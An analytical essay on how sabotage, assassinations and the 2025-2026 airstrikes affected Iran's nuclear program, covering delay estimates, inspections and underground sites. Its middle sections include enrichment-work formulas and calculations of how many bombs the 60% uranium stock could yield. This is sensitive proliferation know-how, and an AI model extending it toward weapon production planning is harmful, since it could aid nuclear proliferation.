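Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four men linked to the nuclear program. Iran blamed Israel. Another scientist, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a bombing in November 2010 and became head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization a few months later.

Killing staff could in principle delay a program in a way that replacing equipment would not fix, since experienced scientists know things they have never written down. But enrichment continued to expand. The Cato Institute puts total production of low-enriched uranium at 8,271 kg by 2013, almost ten times the 2008 figure. Four deaths among thousands of employees would be unlikely to have a noticeable effect on that total. The killings may have mattered more for weaponization, which no inspector was measuring. Nobody outside Iran can say how much they slowed the program, if at all.

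The 2015 nuclear deal had a far larger visible effect than the sabotage before it. Under the deal, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and agreed not to enrich above 3.67%.

### From the Natanz explosion to 60% enrichment

The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran waited a year, then began exceeding the deal's limits in steps. The next wave of sabotage came while it was doing so.

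On 2 July 2020, an explosion and fire destroyed about three-fourths of a new centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz, according to Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. An Iranian spokesman said the loss could slow production of advanced centrifuges. In September, Iran announced it would build a replacement inside the nearby mountains.

Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's organized work on weapon design, was shot dead on a road east of Tehran on 27 November 2020. US intelligence and the IAEA believe that work ended in 2003. Iran again blamed Israel. Within a week, Iran's parliament and the council that reviews legislation had approved a law ordering the government to resume enriching to 20%, install 1,000 more advanced centrifuges and restrict inspections unless sanctions relief came soon. President Hassan Rouhani's government had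 opposed the law as harmful to diplomacy. Iran resumed 20% enrichment in January 2021 and ended the additional inspections in February.

In early April, Iran and the remaining parties to the deal began talks in Vienna on bringing the United States back in. Early on 11 April, sabotage to the electricity network at Natanz blacked out the enrichment plant, according to a letter from Foreign Minister Javad Zarif to the United Nations, reproduced by The Iran Primer. Iranian officials gave conflicting accounts of the damage. Deputy Foreign Minister Abbas Araqchi said 60 centrifuges might need replacing, Nuclear Engineering International reported, while another official spoke of thousands.

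Araqchi announced on 13 April that Iran would enrich to 60%. Crisis Group records that Iran also promised to replace the damaged machines and install another 1,000 with 50% more capacity, and that the IAEA found the preparations almost complete the next day. According to the Associated Press (2021), the speaker of parliament said on 16 April, five days after the sabotage, that enrichment to 60% had begun.

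Enriching uranium to 60% takes well over nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a growing stock of it shortens breakout time even if the country has fewer working centrifuges. Iran was also using two of its more advanced centrifuge models, the IR-4 and IR-6, so the loss of the assembly plant nine months earlier had not stopped it from enriching to 60%.

### Cause or occasion

Rouhani called the 60% decision "an answer to your evilness", as translated in the Associated Press (2021). Araqchi said Iran needed the uranium for medical isotopes, but that does not explain the timing. As a third reason, Rouhani said the saboteurs wanted Iran to be empty-handed in Vienna, but it would arrive "with an even fuller hand" (BBC, *Iran to enrich uranium to 60% after 'wicked' nuclear site attack*).

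Enriching to 60% served both retaliation and bargaining, so the two motives are hard to separate. Iran International's *Rouhani Calls 60% Enrichment 'Answer To Evil-Doing'* reports that in the same speech Rouhani also attacked domestic opponents who feared the talks. If the government had kept negotiating without answering the attack, it would have given them an easy argument.

Several facts suggest that Iran was already moving in this direction. In response to American sanctions, it had repeatedly broken the deal's limits between mid-2019 and January 2020, before the explosion at Natanz. Members of parliament had drafted the December law before Fakhrizadeh's death. On 22 February 2021, seven weeks before the April sabotage, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei said that Iran might enrich to 60% if the country needed it. Iran had also raised enrichment from below 5% to 20% in February 2010, saying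 it needed fuel for a research reactor, when it may not have known about the sabotage at Natanz.

The sabotage may still have changed the timing. Parliament had a draft law in November 2020 but passed it, over the government's objections, only after the killing. Khamenei had mentioned 60% enrichment as a possibility but had not ordered it. Without the April attack, Iran might have kept that step as a threat during the talks, and might never have taken it if the talks had succeeded. The speed of the move to 60% shows that the equipment was ready, but not whether the leaders had already decided to make the move.

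The case that sabotage was the cause is therefore strongest for the timing of the move to 60%, weaker for the move itself, and weakest for what came later. Iran kept making 60% uranium for years, and its stock passed 400 kg by June 2025. Anger over one blackout is a poor explanation for that. A better one is the failure to restore the deal, which left Iran under sanctions and without an agreed limit. Zarif accused Israel of attacking Natanz to prevent a return to the deal. If he was right and the attack contributed to that failure, it advanced the program more by obstructing diplomacy than by angering Iran.

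### How sabotage differs from bombing

A government that commits sabotage can deny it, and the target can play down the damage. In November 2010, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted only that foreign software had created problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges" (quoted by Albright and colleagues). That left him with little to answer for at home and no need to retaliate. Lindsay observes that cyberattacks are most attractive when deterrence is working, which fits this case because the attackers wanted to do damage without starting a war.

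However, deniability works only if the victim goes along with it. Israel did not comment on the blackout of April 2021, but Iran blamed Israel anyway, called the attack nuclear terrorism and escalated within two days, which it had its own reasons to do.

Sabotage also makes engineers distrust their equipment. Stuxnet switched off the warnings that would have alerted operators to changes in centrifuge speed, so they could have blamed bad parts or their own mistakes. If centrifuges already fail often, an engineer who can't tell sabotage from a defect may shut down machines that work. In November 2010, Iran temporarily stopped feeding all the cascades at Natanz. Albright and colleagues could not tell whether damage had forced the shutdown or Iran was trying to remove the worm. Either way, the plant lost production long after the main breakage. In the break-even formula, this suspicion lowers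 k, the pace of work, while the broken machines count toward D.

The slowdown lasts only until the victim finds the cause. Sabotage leaves the plant and most of its staff in place, and the staff can examine the failed equipment, change suppliers and close the gap that let the attacker in. A bombed country learns too, as Iraq did when it dispersed its program after 1981, but knowing how a bomb works does not protect a building from the next one, whereas a computer worm is much less likely to work again on operators who have studied it. Other countries can also study the worm. Albright and colleagues warned that Stuxnet had spread well beyond Iran, and that hostile states might adapt its code to attack American power grids.

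Inspectors remained at Natanz after each attack and visited three days after the blackout, according to The Iran Primer. Outsiders know how little Stuxnet reduced output because inspectors were there. But the law Iran passed after Fakhrizadeh's killing took away some of their access, so even an attack that left the declared plants untouched could make the program harder to monitor.

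## Estimates of the delay from the 2025 and 2026 strikes on Iran

Inspectors could not measure the damage from the 2025 and 2026 strikes as they had with Stuxnet. The IAEA withdrew them in June 2025, and Iran has not let them return to any site that Israel or the United States bombed. Analysts have estimated the delay from satellite images, secret intelligence and guesses about how Iran would rebuild. Their figures range from a few months to "many years".

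### Forecasts from before the strikes

American officials had been forecasting the effect of an attack for more than a decade. In November 2011 Leon Panetta, then US defense secretary, agreed with earlier assessments that a strike would set the program back by three years at most, according to The Forward's *Panetta*. USIP's *Defense Secretary Warns Iran* reports that in December he said an attack would postpone a bomb by "maybe one, possibly two years" at best, depending on whether the attackers could reach their targets. He had a reason to keep the number low, since he argued at the same event that economic and diplomatic pressure was the best way to weaken Iran, according to the Pentagon's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of Defense Leon E. Panetta at the Saban Center* (2011).

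The Iran Project, a group of former American officials and other experts, gave a higher figure in its September 2012 report, *Weighing Benefits and Costs of Military Action Against Iran*. According to Ramsey's summary, *Long list of costs for Military Action Against Iran*, the report estimated that extended strikes by the United States, alone or with Israel, would delay the program by up to four years. It concluded that Israel acting alone probably could not set the program back substantially, and that ensuring Iran never got a bomb would require an air and sea war lasting several years. More than 30 former senior officials and officers endorsed the report, according to the Arms Control Association's *APPENDIX E*, and they also expected an attack to increase Iran's motivation to build a weapon.

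### What the attackers hit

Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The Iranian news site Tabnak gives these dates in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, its Persian text of what it says is the IAEA's November 2026 report. American bombers dropped 14 of the heaviest bunker-busting bombs on the underground enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan, where Iran converted uranium between chemical forms and stored much of its enriched stock.

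The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, two at Natanz and one at Fordow. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists.

The second war, which had broader aims than the first, began on 28 February 2026 with a joint American and Israeli attack whose first strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei. The United States concentrated on Iran's leadership, conventional forces and arms industry, while Israel struck several significant nuclear facilities, including a uranium-processing plant in late March. The two sides agreed a truce on 7 April but have repeatedly exchanged fire since.

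### The published estimates

Five assessments appeared within two weeks of the American strikes. The first, a leaked preliminary report by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), put the delay at less than six months. Officials who disliked the conclusion stressed that the agency had expressed low confidence in it.

The next day, CIA Director John Ratcliffe said new intelligence showed that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said the same day that the attacks had set back Iran's ability to develop nuclear weapons by many years, and that the setback could last indefinitely if Iran did not get access to nuclear material. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told CBS that Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months. On 2 July, the Pentagon's spokesman said the strikes had delayed the program by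 one to two years, probably closer to two.

Reuters reported a later American assessment in May 2026 (*US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say*, The Straits Times). Ephraim Asculai, an Israeli expert who spent more than four decades at the country's Atomic Energy Commission, gave his own estimate in November. Cohen (2026) interviewed him for *The threat from Isfahan*.

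| Date | Who | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2025 | DIA, leaked | less than six months | setback to the program |
| 25 June 2025 | CIA director | years | rebuilding several facilities |
| 25 June 2025 | Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | many years | setback to Iran's ability to develop weapons |
| 29 June 2025 | Grossi | months, or less | restarting some enrichment |
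| 2 July 2025 | Pentagon | one to two years | setback to the program |
| May 2026 | US intelligence, via Reuters | nine months to a year, up from three to six months | time to a weapon |
| November 2026 | Asculai | perhaps no more than two or three years | delay from the military damage |

### A gain of three to nine months

The Reuters report is the most useful of these because it gives estimates from before and after the strikes. Two of its sources said that before June 2025, US agencies thought Iran could probably enrich enough uranium for a bomb and build it in about three to six months. The same two sources and a third said the agencies raised the estimate to between nine months and a year after the strikes. The estimate was unchanged in May 2026, after two months of the second war.

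The gain is the difference between the two ranges, and it depends on which ends of them we compare.

| | Three months before the strikes | Six months before the strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine months afterward | gain of 6 months | gain of 3 months |
| Twelve months afterward | gain of 9 months | gain of 6 months |

If the optimistic and pessimistic cases shifted by the same amount, the strikes delayed the program by six months. That is closer to the DIA's leaked estimate than to the Pentagon's, even though the DIA produced its report in days and the agencies had almost a year to revise theirs.

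A six-month delay is still large for a program that was so close to a bomb. In the break-even formula, W is about 4.5 months and D about six, so Iran would have to work about 2.3 times as fast as before (1 + 6/4.5) to finish as soon as it would have without the strikes.

These figures measure the time from a decision to build, so they don't forecast when Iran will have a bomb. If Iran had started building a weapon in July 2025 and kept to the agencies' schedule, it would have nearly finished by May 2026. The estimate was still nine months to a year, which suggests that the agencies saw little progress or that the new attacks had cancelled out any progress. Grossi's view supports the first explanation. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reports that he said in October 2026 that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities.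 But he was relying on what outsiders could see, and they might not notice work at an undeclared site.

By this measure, the second war added no delay. Eric Brewer, who once led US intelligence assessments of Iran's program, told Reuters this was unsurprising because the United States had not prioritized nuclear targets in its recent strikes. Other analysts pointed out that after June 2025, few major nuclear targets remained that an air force could destroy easily and safely. The repeated strikes Eisenstadt expected may keep Iran from recovering, but the second war shows that later attacks don't necessarily add as much delay as the first.

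The delay is also shorter than Panetta and the Iran Project had forecast, although the attackers used more force than Israel would have used alone. One reason is that Iran's program had advanced. In 2012 Iran had enriched no uranium above 20%, so it still needed its centrifuges for more of the enrichment required for a weapon. By 2025 it had a large stock at 60%, so destroying the centrifuges delayed it less.

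### Why the numbers differ

Some of the estimates look contradictory only because they measure different things. Grossi estimated how long it would take to get a few groups of centrifuges running again, and Ratcliffe how long it would take to rebuild whole facilities. Iran could restart some enrichment in months and still need years to replace Fordow. Neither figure measures the delay to a bomb, since Iran might not need a facility like Fordow to make a few weapons.

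Iran International seems to confuse two of the measures. It describes the May 2026 assessment as the time Iran needs to accumulate enough material for a device, which is closer to breakout time, while the Reuters figures also include the time to build the bomb. The choice of measure can change an estimate by years, even within one interview. The Forward quotes Panetta as saying in early 2012 that Iran would need about a year to produce a bomb and possibly another one to two years to mount it on a delivery system. A writer could accurately report his estimate as one year or three, depending on whether it included delivery.

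President Donald Trump may also have confused breakout time with the time needed to build a weapon. According to Sada El-Balad's *ترامب*, he said in September 2026 that Iran had been about two weeks from having a nuclear weapon when the United States acted. Two weeks is a reasonable figure for breakout time before June 2025, but US intelligence put the time to a weapon at three to six months.

The people making the estimates also have different interests, and those who leak assessments choose which ones to release. Trump had announced that the June strikes "obliterated" the main facilities, so estimates of a short delay embarrassed his administration. The CIA and Pentagon issued their statements while the administration was defending that claim. Grossi wants Iran to readmit his inspectors, and their return is more urgent if Iran could soon enrich uranium again.

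Israel's leaders have had reasons to argue for both long and short estimates of the delay. Just after the June war, a delay of many years meant the strikes had succeeded. By November 2026 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu wanted further strikes and called the threats facing Israel immediate and severe. The Times of Israel's *Mossad's researchers see no urgency for Iran strike* cites a Haaretz report that researchers in the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, saw no immediate need for an attack, while its chief, Roman Gofman, was pressing for one. Haaretz also reported that Gofman had not told the security cabinet about the researchers' view. The Mossad replied that it considers competing assessments in its internal deliberations but declined to discuss details.

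The Israeli military also judged that Iran posed no imminent threat, according to The Times of Israel's *Mossad chief lobbied for fresh US-Israeli strikes on Iran during US trip*. That judgment concerns urgency, not the length of the delay, and is consistent with Iran being a year from a bomb.

An estimate deserves more trust when it is awkward for the government whose experts produced it, and the American assessment of May 2026 contradicted the president in the middle of a war. But Reuters' sources were anonymous, and nobody has published the analysis behind the numbers. Reuters also reported that although the agencies broadly agreed, outlying assessments do occur.

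### How 440.9 kilograms becomes ten bombs

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the June 2025 attacks began, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran producing up to 50 ballistic missiles a month*. The agency estimates how many weapons this could make using its planning figure of 25 kg of uranium-235 per weapon.

440.9 kg × 0.60 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235

264.5 kg ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 bombs

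Put another way, each bomb takes about 42 kg of the 60% uranium.

The calculation assumes that Iran would lose no uranium-235 when enriching the uranium further, but in practice some stays in the waste. If the waste still contained 20% uranium-235, Iran would get about 252 kg of weapons-grade uranium, enough for nine bombs. That may be why press reports often say "nine or ten". The planning figure for the amount of uranium per bomb is also high. At the 15 kg per bomb that Albright assumed for Iraq, the same 252 kg would be enough for about 16.

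Nobody outside Iran knows how much of this uranium survived or where all of it is. The IAEA believes that Iran stored about half in tunnels at Isfahan. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) describes a more detailed estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, Albright's organization, which places 265 to 287 kg at Isfahan, up to 80 kg at Fordow and the rest at Natanz. At 42 kg per bomb, the uranium at Isfahan alone would be enough for six. But two Western officials told Reuters in November 2026 that a significant portion of the uranium was probably deep inside Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified site near Natanz, according to Khaleej Times' *Insight — Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026).

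Most of the material is uranium hexafluoride gas in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so Iran could move it without heavy transport if the tunnels are passable. US agencies reportedly think Iran can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening, though the site is under constant surveillance.

The attackers would have to destroy or permanently bury about 90% of the stock to leave Iran with less than one bomb's worth. American officials have considered sending troops into the Isfahan tunnels to take the stock.

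### Why the uranium matters more than the centrifuges

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Suppose a plant takes in F kilograms of uranium and turns out P kilograms of more enriched product and T kilograms of waste. The work required is

P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f)

where p, t and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and starting material, and

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

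V measures how far the uranium is from an even mixture of the two isotopes, and it rises steeply toward either extreme. The formula gives the work needed to make one bomb's worth of uranium enriched to 90% (27.8 kg, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235) from different starting materials. The last column assumes a small plant of 175 advanced centrifuges, each doing five units of work a year, which is roughly what outside analysts estimate for Iran's IR-6.

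| Starting material | Uranium-235 left in the waste | Work units for one bomb | Time in the small plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.7% | 0.3% | about 5,400 | 6 years |
| Low-enriched uranium, 5% | 0.7% | about 1,200 | 16 months |
| Iran's stock, 60% | 20% | about 60 | less than a month |

These figures are minimums, because real plants lose time to startup and breakdowns. Iran's existing stock has already had nearly 99% of the work needed to turn natural uranium into weapons-grade uranium. Iran installed many thousands of centrifuges over the years, but it could finish enriching this stock with fewer than 200.

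The strikes also made Iran's stockpile of 60% enriched uranium more important. With its full plants, Iran could have replaced a lost stockpile fairly quickly from its low-enriched uranium. With only the small plant in the table, losing the stockpile would add more than 15 months to the time needed for a first bomb, more than twice the six months that the strikes appear to have added. Reuters similarly reported that the unchanged American estimate suggested that significantly impeding the program might require destroying or removing the remaining highly enriched uranium.

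The delay also depends heavily on whether Iran still has a small enrichment plant. On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked, Iran declared a new one at Isfahan. The bombing prevented a visit that inspectors had planned for the 13th. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel network that the attackers targeted. If a few hundred centrifuges are working there, the enrichment part of the delay could shrink to weeks. If the plant was an empty hall, or bombs wrecked it, Iran may have to build another before it can use its stockpile for a compact weapon.

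Before June 2025, Iran could have enriched enough uranium for a bomb in days or weeks, but a weapon would have taken three to six months. Turning the enriched uranium gas into metal, shaping it and assembling the device would have taken longer than enrichment. Israel bombed an unfinished plant at Isfahan that was to make uranium metal, which may account for part of the delay. The published reports don't divide the added months between enrichment and weaponization.

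### The case for a longer delay

The official American estimate may understate the damage to weaponization, which is harder for outsiders to measure than damage to buildings. Albright thinks Israel's killing of leading scientists has made it much less certain that Iran could build a bomb that works as intended. "Knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed," he told Reuters. The killings may have hurt Iran more than they would have hurt a program with a large, active design team. Iran's organized warhead work apparently ended in 2003, so people with direct experience of it were probably few and aging by 2025.

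Asculai disagrees. He says that Iran still has all the personnel and knowledge it needs, and most if not all of the equipment. Yet he allows for a delay of two or three years, much more than the American estimate, so he may be thinking of rebuilding the whole program rather than rushing to build one bomb. Outsiders cannot settle the argument about know-how, because a missing skill might show up only when a component failed, and the scientists' former colleagues may know more or less than Israel supposes.

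Some officials, including US secretary of state Marco Rubio, make a different argument. They say Iran has lost much of its air defenses, so it would struggle to stop an attack on its nuclear sites if it rushed to build a weapon. The White House makes a similar argument about the damage to Iran's arms industry, which it calls a "protective shield" for the nuclear program. The damage to industry may not last as long as the damage to air defenses. By November 2026, according to Western intelligence, Iran was making about 50 ballistic missiles a month, half its prewar rate. Missile factories differ from centrifuge workshops, but the recovery shows that Iran can restore complicated production during a blockade.

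Losing air defenses makes an attempt to interrupt Iran's work more likely to succeed, though it doesn't slow uranium enrichment or bomb assembly. Estimates of the time to a weapon leave this out because they assume that nobody interferes. Suppose, for illustration, that in each month of a rush to build a bomb there is a 10% chance that Israel or the United States discovers the work and stops it. Before June 2025, when Iran needed 4.5 months, it would have had a 62% chance of finishing. If it now needs 10.5 months, its chance is 33%. The six-month delay would nearly halve Iran's chance of success, and the threat of another attack might persuade its leaders not to try.

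The benefit depends on the attackers being able to see what Iran is doing. The IAEA said in its November 2026 report that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). It had no access to Iran's nuclear facilities apart from the Bushehr power plant. The United States has begun offering up to $20 million for information about the program, which may partly make up for the missing inspectors. But if their absence has cut the monthly chance of discovery in the example from 10% to 5%, Iran's chance of finishing in 10.5 months rises to 58%, almost what it was before the strikes.

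## Iran's secrecy and intentions after the strikes

Until June 2025, IAEA inspectors worked in Iran's nuclear facilities almost every day. In the three months before the agency's confidential report of 13 November 2026, they made two visits, both to the Bushehr power plant, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5%, so inspectors can learn little there about a possible bomb.

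### What the inspectors lost

Iran suspended cooperation with the agency's inspectors after the June 2025 war, then let them return to sites the bombs had missed, according to The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts*. By November 2026 only Bushehr was open to them, so the second war seems to have ended most of the access the agency had regained.

Inspectors track nuclear material by weighing it, sealing the containers and leaving cameras running, so they can tell whether anyone has moved it between visits. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". In November 2025 the agency said it had lost that record in Iran. Besides the uranium enriched to 60%, it cannot locate almost 8,600 kg of low-enriched uranium.

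Letting the inspectors back in would not restore the record. They could weigh whatever uranium Iran showed them, but if the total came up short, they would have to work out whether the rest was under rubble or in a hidden plant. The new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which the agency still cannot locate, is a harder problem because inspectors have never seen it. Seventeen months after declaring the plant, Iran had not supplied its design information.

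Iran says the threats against it must end before IAEA inspections can resume. It told the agency that they would not resume "until the root causes of the present situation are addressed", according to an Associated Press report carried in JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*. It complained in particular about President Trump's public threats against its nuclear sites. On 29 November, Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Iran International reported him making much the same argument in December 2025, so the condition predates the second war.

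Iran could resent being bombed while under inspection even if it has nothing to hide, or it could be using that complaint as an excuse to conceal uranium. Grossi has tried to get around the impasse by asking for "incremental steps" instead of a full return of inspectors.

### Pickaxe Mountain and other underground work

Pickaxe Mountain is a tunnel complex about 2 km from the Natanz enrichment plant. Iran has never let inspectors in (Ynet, *Iran's 'insurance policy'?*, 2026). Work began in 2020, the year Iran promised to rebuild its sabotaged centrifuge assembly plant inside the mountains near Natanz.

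The best public evidence about the site comes from *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026), a study by three researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They compared six years of satellite radar images, in which smooth desert looks dark while buildings and compacted roads look bright. They found more construction activity in 2026 than at any earlier time.

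OKDIARIO's *Ni las bombas ni el acuerdo con EEUU lo han frenado* (2026) reports that Iran dug the tunnels and did the first construction between 2020 and April 2024. The site was then much quieter until January 2026, but vehicles have used all the roads heavily since. By July 2026 the southern and eastern entrances were far more heavily reinforced than in September 2025. Workers had also cleared heaps of excavated rock, which suggests that they had moved from digging to building inside. The entrances are U-shaped, which could keep a missile from flying straight in and would weaken a blast.

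Satellite images can't show whether the tunnels contain centrifuges, but US officials told The New York Times that Iran had moved at least some there, and Israeli intelligence reportedly dated the move to the autumn of 2025. The US officials thought Iran was trying to protect the machines from American bombs and was not yet trying to restart them. Iran International's *أكسيوس": وقف الهجمات الأميركية على إيران بعد 13 ليلة متواصلة* reports their view that the lowest halls are deeper than the strongest US conventional bombs can reach. Iranian officials apparently learned how deep those bombs go by examining the damage at Fordow. The attack thus helped Iran judge which of its other sites were safe, much as Stuxnet had shown Iranian engineers how saboteurs could reach their centrifuges.

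There is much less evidence about a second site, near Behjatabad, midway between Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan and about 62 km from each. The Institute for Science and International Security found the first signs of work there in mid-December 2025, followed by a road, tunnels and, by November 2026, the beginnings of a security fence. The institute says that "a nuclear purpose cannot be ruled out", according to The Times of Israel's *US think tank says Iran rapidly building underground facility* (2026). But in Cook's *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (2026), Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute says the site could be a missile base, since its tunnel entrances resemble those at other Iranian military sites.

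In November 2026, unnamed sources told CBS News that Israel's government was worried about how fast Iran was moving its military and nuclear infrastructure underground (*U.S. and Israel considering new assault on Iran, sources say*). Israel wanted another joint attack, so it had a reason to stress the danger. The satellite study independently supports the claim about Pickaxe Mountain, but not the claim about the nuclear program as a whole.

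### What the new leader is said to want

On 24 July 2026 Julian Barnes reported in The New York Times that US intelligence agencies believe Mojtaba Khamenei is far more interested in a nuclear weapon than his father, Ali Khamenei, was. Barnes cited unnamed officials briefed on the assessments. Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 7/28/26* (2026) reprints the opening of his article. Ali Khamenei had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, and many US officials thought his reluctance was genuine. Mojtaba reportedly sees less value in a crude device and favors a thermonuclear warhead that could eventually fit on a long-range missile.

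Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) repeats the officials' caution that much of the intelligence about Khamenei's views dates from before the war. It came from public statements and intercepted conversations. The strike that killed his father also wounded him, and by July he had still not appeared in public. In March, Trump administration officials had said they knew little about his position on a bomb, according to ArcaMax. He was no easier to observe by July, so the firmer judgment may come mostly from rereading old intelligence.

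Mojtaba Khamenei may also have less control than his father had. In *IRGC generals effectively ruling Iran*, Levaton relays another New York Times report that power has shifted to senior commanders of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force. His private opinions are therefore an incomplete guide to what the government will do. The shift doesn't make a bomb less likely, because the Guards have argued for one in the past.

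Barnes's report appeared while Trump was considering escalation, and the newspaper noted that such a conclusion about Iran's leader could help justify it. But the assessment is harder to dismiss as a pretext because it was also awkward for the administration, since it implied that the war had replaced a hesitant leader with a more willing one.

Even if the assessment is right, a preference for an advanced warhead would probably delay Iran's first weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* estimates that a crude explosive device would take months and a missile warhead a year or more. A thermonuclear warhead would presumably take longer still.

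### Higher risk without a decision to build

On 3 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that unnamed Western officials thought the risk of Iran covertly pursuing a weapon was higher than before the first attacks. The officials, who are also unnamed in Iran International's *Iran nuclear weapons risk higher than before attacks* (2026), referred to new IAEA data. According to The Yeshiva World, they were mainly concerned about how little outsiders could now see.

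Losing inspectors can raise the estimated risk even if Iran's behavior hasn't changed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Iran is working secretly on a bomb, and that inspectors would notice such work 80% of the time. If they report nothing suspicious, the chance falls to about 2%:

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 0.02

If outsiders without inspectors would notice the work only 20% of the time, and they again see nothing, the chance that it is happening is about 8%. The estimated risk has nearly quadrupled because seeing nothing is much less reassuring without inspectors. These numbers are invented, but the officials relied on an agency whose main complaint was that it could no longer verify anything, so much of the increase they described probably comes from the loss of inspections.

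Public arguments inside Iran are more direct evidence of a change in attitudes. The Yeshiva World cites a Reuters report that prominent figures in the regime want Iran to leave the NPT and develop a bomb. A CNN report from March 2026, carried by KTVZ, quotes one call to "produce or possess nuclear weapons". In it, Sina Azodi, who has written a book on Iran and the bomb, says fear of an Israeli or American attack was one reason Iran had held back. He thinks "all bets are off" now that both countries have attacked anyway.

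### What Iran has not done

Iran had not left the NPT or announced a decision to build a bomb by early December 2026. In June 2026, President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum with Trump in which Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire or develop nuclear weapons. Khamenei said he had approved the memorandum but disagreed with it "as a matter of principle". Iran and the United States soon accused each other of violating it.

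Iran's continued membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty is weak evidence of restraint, since Iraq hid its enrichment program while it was a member. The absence of any known restart is stronger evidence. US officials told The New York Times in July that Iran had taken no steps to resume its nuclear program. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*, US assessments held that the program might have been set back only six months if Iran had immediately started repairs and enrichment. Instead, more than 17 months have passed without any known enrichment.

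The pause has therefore lasted nearly three times as long as the estimated damage required. The pace of work after a strike, k in the break-even formula, has been close to zero for the part of the program that outsiders can see. This is a problem for Azodi's argument, because Iran could have been enriching again by early 2026 if fear of attack no longer restrained it. Iran's leaders may still fear the next attack, or they may be waiting until Pickaxe Mountain is ready.

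Outsiders could also be missing some of Iran's activity. The day before the second war began, Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported that satellite images showed regular, unexplained activity at the bombed enrichment sites. Iran may have been moving surviving equipment, but inspectors could not go in to check.

### How much of the change the strikes caused

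The loss of inspections is the change most clearly caused by the strikes. Inspectors were working in Iran until Israel attacked, and Iran cites the attacks as its reason for keeping inspectors out.

Iran was hiding and protecting its program long before 2025. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Long, Fraught Timeline of Iran Nuclear Tensions* records that Western intelligence services and an Iranian opposition group exposed the secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. Eslami says Iran built its underground sites because of American and Israeli threats. If so, the expectation of an attack was enough to make Iran build underground.

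The strikes probably led Iran to dig faster, though not immediately. Pickaxe Mountain stayed relatively quiet for about six months after the June 2025 war. Activity picked up in January 2026, a month after work began at Behjatabad and shortly before the second war. Iran may have needed those months to plan and find contractors, or it may have increased activity in response to signs of another attack.

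Iranian officials had also become more interested in a bomb before any airstrikes on their enrichment plants. US intelligence reported in December 2024 that they were discussing the usefulness of nuclear weapons more often, according to The Iran Primer's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Advances*. In February 2025 The New York Times reported new intelligence about plans for a faster, cruder weapon, in an article republished by Deccan Herald as *Iran is developing plans for faster, cruder atomic weapon, US concludes*. By then Israel had badly weakened Iran's allied militias, and Iranian missiles had failed to get through Israeli and American defenses. Iran's military was looking for another way to deter an attack.

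US intelligence agencies said in March 2025 that Ali Khamenei had not ordered Iran to build a nuclear weapon. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Iran's leaders probably believed until about April 2024 that being close to a bomb gave them an advantage. The strikes showed that being close did not protect them. Eisenstadt pointed out that this could strengthen either the supporters or the opponents of building a bomb.

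Ali Khamenei's death is harder to separate from the strikes because one of them killed him. But that attack was different from the attacks on nuclear sites, and the June 2025 war had left him in power. The intelligence about the views of his son Mojtaba mostly predates the 2026 war, so it cannot show that the war made Mojtaba want a bomb. He may already have wanted one when the war brought him to power. The Jerusalem Post reports that US agencies believe the killing intensified Iran's nuclear ambitions. Iran International's fuller account is conditional, saying that if the war has pushed Iran toward a weapon, that would be a major consequence of the killing.

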